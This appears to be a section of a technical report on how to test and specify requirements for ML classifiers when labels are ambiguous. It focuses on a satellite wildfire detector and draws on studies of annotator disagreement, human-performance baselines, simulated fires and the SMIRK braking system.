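The York team encountered borderline cases in the last test of its detector, a simulated satellite pass over Oregon. Hawkins and colleagues ran the network on real Landsat 8 images in a hardware simulation of its working conditions. They ruled out FIRMS as a reference because its images were taken at a different time, so they judged the network's 921 separate detections by eye.

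They displayed the image in the bands that show fire best, which makes active fire look bright blue. Some areas were a medium or dull blue, and it was unclear whether these were fires. The team therefore scored the pass under three standards, which it called generous, moderate and critical:

| | Generous | Moderate | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull blue area that the network left unmarked | Correctly ignored | Possibly a missed fire, depending on brightness | A missed fire, even if very dull |
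| Small, isolated area that the network marked | Correct if bright or medium blue | Possibly false if dull; false if bright but apparently in a built-up area | Possibly false even if medium blue |
| Missed fires | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| False detections | 0 | 27 | 96 |

Under the generous standard, the team also counted a fire as fully detected if the mask covered only part of it.

Hawkins and colleagues say they used three standards to try to eliminate subjectivity. Some remains, because two people could disagree about whether a patch is medium or dull blue, and under several of the rules a patch only "may" count as an error. But comparing the standards shows that the scoring can change the number of false detections from 0 to 96, which a single set of labels would have hidden.

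One team applied all three standards, so that range doesn't measure disagreement between people. Hawkins and colleagues don't say how many people inspected the image or whether any of them worked independently. The inspectors also looked at the network's masks alongside the image, which may have made them more inclined to accept the masks.

The shades of blue don't distinguish between the three reasons for disagreement. A dull patch could be a few embers, where the disagreement is about the definition of fire, or a strong fire under thin smoke, where information is missing. The moderate rule about built-up areas also deals with missing information. A bright patch in a town may be a roof or a burning building, and an earlier image of the same place might show which, though a sharper definition of fire wouldn't.

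The critical standard is better understood as a worst-case score that resolves doubtful cases against the network. It doesn't correspond to any consistent definition of fire. For example, if the network marked a small, medium-blue area far from any other detection, the team could count a false detection. If the network ignored the same area, the team could count a missed fire, because even much duller areas counted as misses.

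### Checking the arithmetic

The network met the 95% detection requirement under all three standards. Under the critical standard, 825 of its 921 detections were correct and it missed 7 fires, so it found 99.2% of them. It could have missed 43 and still passed. This is good evidence that the doubtful patches didn't determine whether the network passed, but only for fires that a person could see in the same image.

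The result for false detections is much weaker. The limit, which the team took from FIRMS, is 52 a month. Hawkins and colleagues report that the network met it under the generous and moderate standards and "marginally missed" it under the critical one. But the network made 96 false detections a month under the critical standard, which is 85% over the limit.

They also compared a single pass with an allowance for a whole month, during which eight satellites would pass over Oregon many times. Under the moderate standard, the 27 false detections from this pass would leave only 25 for the rest of the month, so a second pass like it would exceed the limit.

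In fairness to the network, this pass may have been unusually busy. Its 921 detections are almost a fifth of the 5,000 that the team gives for FIRMS across the United States in an average month. Many of them may have been separate pieces of the same large fire. A rate allows for this better than a count does:

| | False detections | Share of 921 detections |
|---|---|---|
| At the FIRMS rate of 1.04% | 9 or 10 | 1.04% |
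| Moderate standard | 27 | 2.9% |
| Critical standard | 96 | 10.4% |

Even under the moderate standard, the network's rate of false detections was nearly three times that of FIRMS. The comparison is rough because a FIRMS detection covers a much larger area than a Landsat pixel, but it does not support the claim that the network matched the existing service.

Hawkins and colleagues print slightly different percentages, 2.85% and 9.44%. They say they divided the false detections by 921, but these figures come from dividing by 921 plus the false detections. They also say they divided the missed fires by 921 plus the missed fires, but the printed 0.76% for the critical standard matches 7 divided by 921 alone. They seem to have swapped the two denominators, which doesn't change whether the network passed.

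The published results also don't show how many of the 27 or 96 false detections were in frames without a real fire, the only frames that count under MLSR3.

### Passing under every reasonable definition

The three standards suggest a rule for borderline cases. The tester counts a requirement as met only if the classifier meets it under every reasonable sharpening of the definition. A sharpening is a more precise version that settles the borderline cases and leaves the clear ones unchanged. Some philosophers treat vague words similarly. In their theory, called supervaluationism, a sentence such as "that man is bald" is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making "bald" precise.

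By this rule, the York network met its detection requirement in the simulated pass, at least for visible fires. The pass didn't show that the network met the limit on false detections. It may have met that limit under some sharpenings, because the critical count of 96 is a worst case and a consistent definition could give a lower number.

An invented example shows how the rule works. A test image contains 1,000 clear fires and 100 patches of embers, and two detectors mark different shares of each:

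| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear fires found, out of 1,000 | 970 | 955 |
| Ember patches marked, out of 100 | 40 | 92 |
| Recall if embers are not fires | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| Recall if embers are fires | 91.8% | 95.2% |
| Recall if every ember patch counts against the detector | 91.5% | 94.7% |

Detector A is better at finding clear fires, but it meets a 95% requirement only if embers don't count. Detector B meets it under both definitions. But B fails on the worst-case score in the last row, where the tester drops the 92 patches B marked and counts the 8 B ignored as missed fires. A worst-case score is therefore a safe test but sometimes too strict, because possibly no one holds a definition that splits the patches this way.

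The tester should still try definitions between the two extremes. Suppose the 8 patches that detector B did not flag were the brightest of the 100. A definition that included only those 8 would give detector B the worst-case recall of 94.7%, even though the detector passes when all the patches count and when none do.

The rule is harder to satisfy when there is also a limit on false alerts. If embers aren't fires, detector B has 92 false alerts from ember patches, over a limit of 52, while detector A has 40. Neither detector meets both requirements under both definitions. If there were 200 ember patches, no detector could, because finding 95% of fires under the broad definition would require marking at least 140 of those patches, all of which would be false alerts under the narrow definition. More training wouldn't help in that case until someone decided whether embers count as fires.

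One objection is that the rule may only replace an argument about fires with an argument about definitions, because someone has to decide which sharpenings are reasonable, and "reasonable" is vague too. A team that wants its classifier to pass could leave out the strictest definition, and a critic who wants it to fail could add one that counts any sun-warmed rock as a fire.

The second argument is easier to have openly, because the fire service can choose the list of definitions before the test and record why each one is there. It can exclude the warm rock because no one would send a crew to it, and the York critical standard because, under that standard, the same patch can be an error whether or not the network marks it. People may still disagree about a few definitions, but this matters only if one of them changes the result, and probably none would change York's detection rate.

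I think this reply works only if the list comes first. The York team introduced its standards after finding ambiguous cases during the analysis. By that stage, people can already see which choices would help.

The rule also treats all borderline errors as equally serious, but users may not. Papenmeier and colleagues showed 225 people the output of invented text classifiers. Three of these were 73% accurate, but one made its mistakes on easy items, one on difficult items and one on impossible items. Mistakes lowered people's estimates of accuracy less when the items were harder to classify. The York team worried that false alerts would lead operators to ignore real ones, and a false alert about a factory roof would probably make this more likely than one about embers. However, Papenmeier's study used sentences about laptops and jackets, so its findings may not apply to firefighting, and a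 wasted trip uses the same resources whatever the crew thinks of the mistake.

### Measuring agreement between people

To find out how much people disagree, a tester has to give the same items to at least two of them. The simplest measure is the share of items on which they agree, but this can look high when one answer is much more common. Suppose two analysts label the same 100 tiles:

| | Analyst B: fire | Analyst B: no fire |
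|---|---|---|
| Analyst A: fire | 6 | 4 |
| Analyst A: no fire | 4 | 86 |

The two analysts agree on 92 of the 100 tiles, including 86 in which neither sees a fire. Of the 14 tiles that at least one analyst labelled as fire, they agree on only 6.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each analyst labels 10% of the tiles as fire. If their answers were unrelated, both would choose "fire" on 1% of tiles and "no fire" on 81%, for a chance agreement of 82%. Their observed agreement is 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

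Kappa does not show why people disagree, and it also depends on how common each answer is. If the analysts agreed that 46 tiles showed fire and 46 did not, and split on the other 8 as before, they would again agree on 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. Comparing kappas from a fire season and a wet winter could therefore be misleading.

Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, used kappa to study images of skin lesions that are hard for both people and machines to diagnose. They trained five types of neural network and selected 190 images that the networks consistently misclassified and 80 that all of them got right. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed the images without seeing the labels.

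| | Images the networks got right | Images the networks got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between the dermatologists' majority diagnosis and the label | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Agreement among the dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.456 | 0.275 |

Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two people. On the difficult images, the majority diagnosis matched the labels little more often than chance would predict. Wrong labels could be part of the reason, but they wouldn't explain why the dermatologists also agreed less with one another. Some of the images lacked information. The dermatologists had trouble diagnosing 18 of the 270 because those images were blurred or of poor quality.

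None of the fire studies, including Hawkins and colleagues, reports a kappa for two people who labelled the same fires. Fusioka, *Land8Fire* and Mitra and colleagues each relied on one person to draw or check the masks. The nearest evidence is the lab members' average of 74.4% on the FIgLib smoke images. They had seen less of each sequence than the expert who set the labels, so missing information probably explains much of the gap.

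Research on skin tone gives some idea of how well people agree about shades. For *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators followed a strict ten-page protocol to place people on a ten-step scale. On the images used to check agreement, they chose the same step only 38.8% of the time, but were within one step 88% of the time. A standard reliability score was an excellent 0.939, because the annotators broadly agreed on who was lighter or darker.

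The York inspectors had a similar task when they sorted patches into bright, medium and dull blue. People would probably agree about the order of the patches but not about where to draw the lines between the categories, even with detailed instructions, and the number of false detections depends on where those lines are drawn.

### What a single label leaves out

When several people label the same item, testers usually combine their answers in one of three ways.

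A majority vote records the most common answer. This removes many isolated mistakes, but it also gives a 3–2 split the same label as a unanimous vote. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), at least five pathologists on a panel agreed in 720 of 792 cases (90.9%), but the whole panel agreed in only 424 (53.5%). A voted label would hide at least one dissenting opinion in the remaining 296 of those 720 cases. For melanomas that had not yet become invasive, the panel was unanimous in only 10 of 73 cases.

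**Expert adjudication** lets a senior person decide disputed items. This works well if the adjudicator has better information, such as a report from a crew at the site, or can spot a mistake the others made. If the adjudicator sees only the same smoky image, the decision adds one more opinion and discards the earlier ones. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues for treating such a decision as one more opinion, because a different adjudicator might have chosen the other label. An adjudicator can also help by applying one definition consistently, but the classifier then has to match that person's definition.

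**A label distribution** records the share of votes for each answer, such as 60% fire and 40% no fire. This preserves the disagreement but not the reasons for it. A 60–40 split over embers looks the same as a 60–40 split over a patch hidden by smoke. The shares also don't show whether 5 people voted or 500. A dispatcher still has to make a yes-or-no decision about sending a crew.

### When experts fail the test

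Elangovan and colleagues show that majority labels can make experts look incompetent. They model an expert's answer as a biased coin toss. If three of five experts chose an answer, they assume that another expert from the same field has a 60% chance of choosing it too. That expert's expected accuracy on such items is therefore 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Five radiologists labelled each of 500 chest X-rays for a range of findings, and the majority answer became the label. Three other radiologists, tested on the same X-rays, matched the label 95% of the time when all five had agreed, but only 63% of the time when the vote was 3–2, close to the predicted 60%.

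The same X-rays show how doubtful labels can hide differences between experts and AI models. The scores below are F1, and "support devices" are things like tubes and pacemakers:

| Finding | Labellers who agreed | X-rays | Three radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Support devices | 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
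| Enlarged heart | 5 of 5 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Enlarged heart | Any majority | 500 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

For an enlarged heart, the model scored nearly as high as the radiologists overall (0.66 against 0.68), but its score on the unanimous X-rays was half of theirs. The gap on the unanimous X-rays is uncertain because only about 6 of the 162 showed an enlarged heart. The result for support devices is much more reliable because it is based on about 158 positive X-rays.

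Elangovan and colleagues also analysed about 200,000 mammograms, but they had no extra doctors to test. They simulated one by drawing answers from the doctors who had produced the labels, so the result was bound to match their formula closely.

The 60% figure is the expected score of another expert who behaves like the others, not a ceiling for every classifier. A classifier that learned which answer most experts prefer could match the majority more often than a typical expert does. Elangovan and colleagues themselves cite a study in which models scored 67% on uncertain items and people scored 57%.

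Even so, the coin-toss model implies that a competent fire analyst could fail a 95% recall requirement. Suppose the analyst matches the label on 98% of unanimous fires and 60% of fires with a 3–2 vote. If one labelled fire in ten had a 3–2 vote and the rest were unanimous, the analyst's expected recall would be 94.2%. The tester would need to know how many of the labels were that uncertain before blaming a detector for a similar score.

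Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement. This is sensible as long as the tester doesn't ignore the uncertain items. Annotators are likely to disagree most about faint, smoky or very small fires, which are largely what an early warning system is meant to find. A detector could do extremely well on tiles that all annotators labelled the same way and still be of little use because it misses these fires.

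### Keeping the uncertainty in the score

Stutz and colleagues developed a way to score a classifier without first choosing a single label for each item. They applied it to photographs of skin conditions, which a classifier had to sort into 419 possibilities. Several dermatologists had given each case a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and earlier researchers had combined the lists for each case into one "correct" answer.

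Stutz and colleagues used a statistical model to generate 1,000 plausible sets of probabilities for each case, based on the dermatologists' lists of possible conditions. The most probable condition in each set counted as the correct answer for one round of scoring. This answer was nearly always the same when the dermatologists agreed, but it varied between rounds when they were split. In those split cases, a classifier got credit in proportion to how often it matched the answer.

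In one case, six dermatologists mainly suspected either a hemangioma (a usually harmless growth of blood vessels) or a melanoma. One classifier's three suggestions included hemangioma but not melanoma, while another's included both. If the tester had recorded only "hemangioma" as the answer, both classifiers would have been marked correct. Under one of the statistical models, the classifier that omitted melanoma got 70% credit and the other got 100%, which seems to better reflect the danger to the patient.

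For at least a quarter of the cases, the most probable condition was significantly uncertain. The measured accuracy of one classifier varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable sets of answers. A classifier measured at 96% accuracy could therefore pass or fail a 95% requirement depending on the set of answers used, with no change in its output.

Stutz and colleagues grouped the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk, which made the labels more certain on average but left many cases unclear. "Accuracy on high-risk cases" has no fixed meaning when which cases are high-risk can't be determined from the dermatologists' answers. "95% of real fires" has the same problem if nobody can say which patches are real fires.

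The method has a setting for how much to trust the annotators, and the data don't determine its value. With complete trust, the uncertainty disappears and the method gives an ordinary score. Stutz and colleagues therefore report results over a range of settings, much as a tester might report results under several definitions of fire. Like the Dawid–Skene model, their model assumes that annotators err independently. It also can't distinguish missing information from mistakes.

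Single labels can also make a classifier's uncertainty estimates unreliable. Conformal prediction makes a classifier give a set of possible answers that includes the correct one at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023) reports a test on skin conditions with a target rate of 72%. When the researchers calibrated the method on voted labels, its coverage of the experts' opinions fell short of the target by an average of 10%. Calibrating on labels drawn from the full range of expert opinion closed the gap.

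### Stable rankings and unstable scores

Developers often use test scores to choose between classifiers, so it matters whether different annotators would produce the same ranking. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) argue that majority vote makes rankings unstable, since a few people can reverse a close vote. Their alternative method estimates each annotator's reliability and gives partial credit for uncertain items.

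They tested the new method on four sets of human judgments by repeatedly leaving out some annotators and ranking the AI systems again. The clearest gain was on MT-Bench, where 65 people had judged answers from six chatbots and were unanimous on only 16.6% of them. The standard deviation of a chatbot's rank averaged 0.259 places under majority vote and 0.197 under the new method. That is a modest improvement, and the two methods ranked the six chatbots in the same order when all the annotators were included.

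On two other sets, each with only two systems, the rankings never changed under either method. On the fourth, which had two annotators and 39 medical summaries, the new method was less stable than majority vote (0.587 against 0.503), probably because there were too few labels to estimate the annotators' reliability well. The evidence that majority vote distorts rankings is therefore fairly weak.

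The scores themselves changed more. On MT-Bench, the chatbot Vicuna scored 0.478 under majority vote and 0.622 under the new method, while staying in fourth place. A developer choosing the best chatbot could ignore that difference. But a safety requirement sets a fixed threshold, and if it had been 0.55, the same answers would have failed under majority vote and passed under the new method.

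## Ways to write a requirement that can be tested

A requirement is testable if two testers who follow it independently would reach the same verdict. MLSR2 falls short because its wording leaves open what counts as a real fire. A team can settle this in at least five ways:

| What settles the answer | Possible wording for a wildfire detector |
|---|---|
| A procedure | The component must detect 95% of the fires that the Schroeder daytime tests find. |
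| Human performance | If analysts can still recognise a fire after someone adds haze to the image, the component must still detect it. |
| Fires made for the test | The component must detect 95% of test fires of a stated size and temperature. |
| A relation between two outputs | If the component detects a fire, it must also detect the same fire when it burns hotter. |
| An undecided category | The component must detect 95% of the fires that the testers can confirm, and they may leave at most 2% of cases undecided. |

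A single requirement can combine several of these.

### Following a procedure

Anyone with the images and the published formulas can run the Schroeder tests and get the same list of fires without visiting the sites, which is useful when a developer and a regulator have to agree on a result. The tests also preserve some expert judgement, because Schroeder and colleagues set the thresholds partly from pixels that image analysts had classified with support from aerial photographs and other fire data.

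When a requirement defines a fire as anything that passes a procedure's tests, the procedure's mistakes become correct by definition. A hot roof that passes counts as a fire, and a component that ignores it is scored as having missed one. Training the component to recognise roofs would therefore lower its score.

A team can reasonably test whether the component reproduces the labelling procedure and use separate evidence to show how often the procedure is right about fires, but these two results don't determine the component's true recall. Suppose the procedure finds 90 of 100 fires and raises no false alarms, and the component finds 95% of those 90. The component has then found 85 or 86 of the fires the procedure found, plus anywhere from none to all of the ten it missed, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 85% to 95%. The procedure therefore has to be considerably better than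 the target before agreement with it is enough to show that the component meets the target.

### Matching what people can see

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the machine's either. Its example is recognising cars in photographs altered by frost, blur, noise or one of five other changes.

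They first needed a measure of how much an image had changed. The setting on the editing software is a poor guide, because the same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark photograph and hide one in a pale photograph. They used visual information fidelity, an existing measure of image quality that is 1 for a perfect copy and lower for a degraded one. Their "visual change" is 1 minus this value, or 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image.

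About 2,000 people then looked at original and altered images for a fifth of a second each and chose "car" or "not car". For each of the eight changes, the team used 1,000 pairs of images, showed every image to five people, and never showed anyone two versions of the same image. They sorted the answers by the amount of visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals.

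For frost, that point was a visual change of 0.84, so a component must be at least as accurate on images frosted up to that level as on the originals. A second version of the requirement needs no labels for the test images. People mostly kept their answers up to a visual change of 0.91, so within that range the component must keep its own answers as often as it does when the change is barely noticeable. A component that is consistently wrong can pass this test, so the second version can't replace the first.

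Hu and colleagues tested 13 existing networks, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, although some were only slightly less accurate on noisy images than on the originals. ResNet50, a widely used network, was 99.5% accurate on the original images and 99.1% accurate on the noisy ones. The difference was 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass, the difference plus 1.645 standard deviations had to be zero or less, so ResNet50 would have needed to be about 1 point more accurate on the noisy images than on the originals, which would require an accuracy above 100%.

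The failure is therefore better evidence of a flaw in the test than of a flaw in ResNet50. Larger samples would help, but a component that was exactly as good on altered images as on unaltered ones would still usually fail. Stating how far accuracy may fall would fix this. With an allowed drop of 1.5 percentage points, ResNet50 would have narrowly passed.

For wildfires, a team could take clear images of well-documented fires, add increasing amounts of haze, and find out when trained analysts stop recognising the fires. The analysts' results would be used only to set how much haze the classifier must tolerate. The labels would come from the original fires, so an analyst's mistake about a hazy image wouldn't become a wrong label.

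Human performance can be the standard even for a sensor that measures light people can't see, because the requirement sets only a minimum. Analysts view short-wave infrared as artificial colours, and a network might reasonably exceed the minimum by detecting fires that no analyst could. The limits depend on the images and on how long people look at them, so a satellite team would have to run its own experiment. Hu and colleagues found a frost limit of 0.84 for ordinary photographs but only 0.61 for a set of very small, blurry ones. Viewing took only about 1,000 seconds in total for each kind of change in their study, although fire analysts are harder to recruit than online workers.

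### Making the fires

Testers don't have to label a fire they lit themselves. Schroeder and colleagues used two experimental fires, both rectangular beds of firewood, and instruments on the ground measured their temperatures as Landsat 8 passed. A handheld sensor measured about 970 kelvin at the German fire. At the Brazilian fire, two thermal cameras and a radiometer on a five-metre tower measured 870 ± 153 kelvin. The size, location, time and temperature of each fire all came from sources other than the satellite.

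Both fires were easy to detect because they exceeded the nominal limit of the satellite's channel 7 and appeared roughly eight to twelve times as bright as the ground beside them. Two detections in two attempts are also weak statistical evidence, since a detector that finds only 22% of such fires would find both 5% of the time. To show a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, a team would need to test the detector on 59 fires without a miss.

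Simulated fires are much cheaper. Schroeder and colleagues added them to real images by calculating how much light a fire of a given size and temperature would emit in channels 5, 6 and 7, allowing for atmospheric absorption. Testers could do the same for the York network's three bands and add thousands of simulated fires to images of Oregon.

However, the simulation has to spread a fire's light into neighbouring pixels, as happened around both experimental fires. A simulated fire that brightens exactly one pixel lacks this halo, so a network that had learned to use the halo might miss the simulated fire and detect the real one, or the reverse.

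Makers of smoke detectors for buildings use standard test fires. The EN 54 and ISO 7240 standards specify the fuel and its arrangement for each test fire, such as smouldering wood, glowing cotton, burning plastic foam or a tray of heptane. The detector has to raise the alarm before the fire reaches a defined end point. Another laboratory can repeat the test, and nobody has to decide afterwards whether there was a fire.

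Testers can also simulate the entire scene. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Because the simulator places each pedestrian, it can output exactly which pixels the pedestrian occupies. The team scripted 4,928 scenes with eight figures, including a child and a construction worker, and varied their speed, direction and distance from the car. They used different figures for training and for the final verification.

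Even with exact labels, SMIRK's scoring rule could count a useful detection as an error. The detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and a box counts as correct only if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5. In one image, something below the visible arm, probably a single pixel of the pedestrian, made the true box much larger. The detector's box therefore scored 0.3 and counted as a false positive, even though braking would still have been the right response.

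A measured detection rate also depends on its denominator. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK found 96.1% of pedestrians within 80 metres in the verification images, against a requirement of 93%. They divided by all the images, including nearly 6,000 without a pedestrian. Dividing by only the images that contained one gives 99.9%.

In a full simulation, testers can check for the harm itself. In 25 test scenes with a pedestrian, SMIRK always recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The brakes had almost no time to act, so a more accurate detector would not have prevented the collision.

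Testers can stage a fire or a pedestrian but can't stage everything that might be mistaken for one, which is the main weakness of made examples. Nothing appears in SMIRK's world unless someone scripts it, and the team's only deliberate distractions were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this severely limits the negative examples, and they consider it an open question how to specify them.

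A tester can insert simulated fires into real satellite images, which already contain sources of false alarms such as roofs, solar farms and bare soil, and count how many of those fires the classifier misses. False alarms can be measured on the unaltered images, but those images still need labels, so this method solves only about half of the problem.

### Comparing two outputs

Some requirements need no label because they concern how the component's output should change when its input changes. *veriFIRE* (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022) describes one for an aircraft-mounted wildfire detector that Elbit Systems was developing. One neural network picks out suspicious areas in infrared images, and a second scores each area. The system reports a fire if the score exceeds a threshold that depends on the client's needs.

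Potential clients wanted a guarantee that if the system detects a small fire, it will also detect a stronger one in the same scene. Amir and colleagues write this as a rule about the second network, N. Let s be the infrared signal of a fire, b a background without one, and ε the strength of the fire. Then:

if ε₁ ≥ ε₂, then N(b + ε₁s) ≥ N(b + ε₂s)

Strengthening the fire must never lower the classifier's score. A test can try only some values of ε, which sets the fire's strength. A verification program can prove the rule for a given fire and background if it shows mathematically that no pair of values breaks it. Proving the rule for every possible fire and background would be much harder. The 2022 paper is a progress report and gives no verification results.

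On its own, the rule does not guarantee any detections, because a network that gives every image a score of zero satisfies it. It becomes useful when combined with a test on small fires. If the component finds a fire of the smallest size that matters, and the rule holds for that scene, it will also find every stronger version of that fire. Testers can therefore concentrate on the smallest fires without repeating each test at every strength.

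The rule also depends on how fires appear to the sensor. Amir and colleagues add the fire's signal to the background, which they consider a good approximation for early fires smaller than a pixel. It would be a bad approximation for the centre of the Rim fire, which overloaded Landsat's channel 7 and caused it to record values close to zero. A detector could therefore satisfy the rule and still miss the hottest part of a real fire. Testers could include the overload in the simulation, but the formula would then be more complicated and probably harder to verify.

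### Leaving some cases undecided

A requirement can also let testers label a case as undecided, such as a patch under thin smoke that may or may not be burning, so that they don't have to guess. It then needs to limit how many cases can be labeled this way and specify what happens to them.

Without a limit, a team could put every difficult fire into the undecided category and report a high score on the rest. Testers can prevent this by choosing the undecided cases before they see the component's output and declaring that the test has no result if there are too many. In the simulated pass over Oregon, the York team counted 96 of the 921 detections as correct under its generous standard but false under its critical one. A 2% limit would have allowed about 18 undecided detections, so the team would have needed better evidence, such as an aircraft image, before reporting either a pass or a failure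 on false alerts.

A component can have its own undecided category, but this can increase missed detections, as it did in SMIRK. A second network checks whether each supposed pedestrian resembles the training data, and the car doesn't brake for anything the network rejects. In the verification images within 80 metres, this check reduced false positives from 330 to 23, which brought SMIRK under its false-positive limit, but it raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972.

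SMIRK still met its requirement on misses, but the added misses were very unevenly spread. The published results for each group show that 2,546 of the 2,762 correct detections that the check rejected (92%) were of the male construction worker, and only 13 were of the woman. The training figures were two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes, so the check may have rejected the construction worker because he looked different from them.

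An overall limit on undecided cases can hide a much higher rate in one group, such as road workers, who are a particularly bad group for a car to miss. The limit should therefore apply separately to each important group, such as small fires or fires in towns. The requirement should also specify how undecided cases are handled, since a satellite can send an uncertain image to a person on the ground, but a car about to hit something has no time for human review.

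### MLSR2 and MLSR3, rewritten

The version below combines several of these methods. The wording is this report's, not the York team's, and a fire service would need to replace many of the numbers.

- **Fire:** vegetation that is alight when the satellite takes the image, whether or not someone lit it deliberately. Burning patches less than 200 metres apart count as one fire.
- **Size and heat:** the component must find fires with at least 100 square metres alight at an average of 800 kelvin or more.
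- **Viewing conditions:** any land in Oregon, including towns, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, with no cloud over the fire. Smoke does not excuse a miss.
- **Alert:** one group of touching pixels that the component marks as fire. An alert is correct if every pixel in it is within 200 metres of a fire of any size. Otherwise it is false.
- **MLSR2:** the component must find at least 95% of fires with 100 to 900 square metres alight, and at least 95% of larger ones. It finds a fire if a correct alert comes within 200 metres of it.
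- **MLSR3:** the component must raise no more than 52 false alerts a month over Oregon, counting all eight satellites together.
- **Reference procedure:** the component must meet MLSR2 on simulated fires planted in real images and again on real fires, including planned burns. Testers find the real fires with infrared images from aircraft on routes chosen without using existing fire reports. For MLSR3, two analysts judge the alerts mixed with randomly chosen places, without knowing which are which, using independent evidence from within 10 minutes of the satellite image.
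- **Undecided cases:** if the evidence can't settle a case, it counts as a missed fire if the component ignored it and as a false alert if the component reported it. If more than 2% of cases in any size class or land type are undecided, the test has no result.
- **Label error:** testers subtract the possible error in the reference position from the 200 metres. A second team rechecks a random sample, including places where neither the component nor the reference found a fire. The component must pass under the worst error rates that this sample can't rule out.
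- **Confidence:** both limits must hold with 95% confidence. The calculation treats repeated images of the same fire or building as one group.

### What the clauses fix

The definition of a fire replaces the York documents' mixture of "emergency", "active wildfire" and "real fire". Under this definition, the farmer's stubble burn is a fire and a steel mill isn't, so an alert about the mill counts as false. This is stricter than the rule behind the FIRMS figure. If the ground station filters out known industrial sites before sending alerts, the team could count only the alerts it sends, but it would then have to check that the filter doesn't also remove real fires next to a factory.

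The limits on size and heat replace the Schroeder conditions, which could include a fire on uniform land but exclude the same fire on patchy land. They also determine whether a line of flames 200 metres long and 10 metres deep is in scope, since it has 2,000 square metres alight. By Planck's law, 100 square metres at 800 kelvin emits about seven times as much light in channel 7 as the 4 square metres of burning wood that the daytime tests have an even chance of detecting. The requirement should therefore be difficult but physically possible to meet.

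The requirement still excludes peat smouldering at 500 kelvin, but the fire service can see this from the number and decide whether it needs another way to find peat fires. It may also want a lower size limit as sensors improve, since FireSat's stated minimum fire size of 5 by 5 metres is a quarter of the area required here.

Failing to detect a fire below the required minimum size doesn't count as a miss, but an alert about it is still correct. Otherwise, if a sensitive detector found a real fire too small to appear in the reference data, its alert would count as a false alarm.

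The viewing conditions make clear whether a satellite has "acquired" a fire under cloud. Testers need a cloud map that doesn't depend on the component, and they should report how many fires the clouds hid, since those fires are just as dangerous. The requirement still covers towns, so the York network would probably fail it, given its results in Tokyo. The fire service would then have to accept that limitation openly or ask for a better detector.

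Counting whole fires in two size classes prevents the detection of one large fire from hiding many missed small ones. A component can't succeed by marking the entire frame, because every pixel in an alert must be close to a fire. MLSR3 counts alerts instead of frames, so it now includes a false alert about a roof 15 kilometres from a real fire.

The planted fires provide exact labels in large numbers, and the real ones show whether the simulation left out something important. Testers can also raise the temperature of each planted fire that the component found and count a miss if the detection disappears. The Schroeder tests can suggest places to look, but they can't establish what was burning, because the network may make the same errors. FireSat could eventually provide a second source. According to International Fire and Safety Journal's *FireSat satellite captures first wildfire images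 for global fire monitoring*, the complete system will scan high-risk regions every 20 minutes, so one of its images should always be within 10 minutes of the detector's. But it also relies on infrared, so testers would still need other evidence for solar farms and hot roofs.

Hawkins and colleagues planned to keep checking the detector against other fire data after launch and to update its software if necessary. They could use the same reference procedure for those checks, as long as they don't train the update on the test fires.

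The clause on undecided cases applies when information is missing. Counting such a case against the component is strict but fair, because the patch was either burning or not, and the unfavourable answer could be true. If a dispute is instead about the meaning of "alight", the fire service should choose a definition before anyone sees the component's answers, or require the component to pass under every reasonable definition.

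The label-error clause stops the team from using the position tolerance twice. If the reference could be wrong by 50 metres, the tester allows the component an error of only 150 metres. The clause also avoids the usual corrections for label error, which can fail when the component and the reference make the same mistakes.

### The price of precision

The most obvious cost is a larger and more expensive test. Suppose the testers have 500 real fires in one size class. The table shows how many of them the component can miss as each clause takes effect, with invented figures for the last two rows:

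| What the testers allow for | Misses still permitted |
|---|---|
| A detection rate of 95% | 25 |
| 95% confidence, if the fires are independent | 16 |
| Four undecided patches that the component ignored | 12 |
| Five fires that both the component and the reference may have missed | 7 |

The testers have confirmed 491 of the 500 as fires, and the other nine are undecided or only possible fires. To meet a requirement of 95%, the component has to find 484 of the confirmed fires, or 98.6%.

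Some good components will fail the test. Even without the last two rows, a component that truly finds 97% of fires would miss more than 16 out of 500 about a third of the time. The team can reduce that risk by testing on more fires or improving the reference, but both cost money. Flying aircraft over areas with no reported fires would probably cost the most, but it is also the only part of the procedure likely to find the fires that everyone else missed.

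MLSR3 becomes stricter in the same way. If false alerts were independent, a component tested on a full month of images could raise at most 39 to show with 95% confidence that its monthly rate was no higher than 52. In practice, false alerts cluster, because the same roof can cause one on every clear day, so the team might need several months of images.

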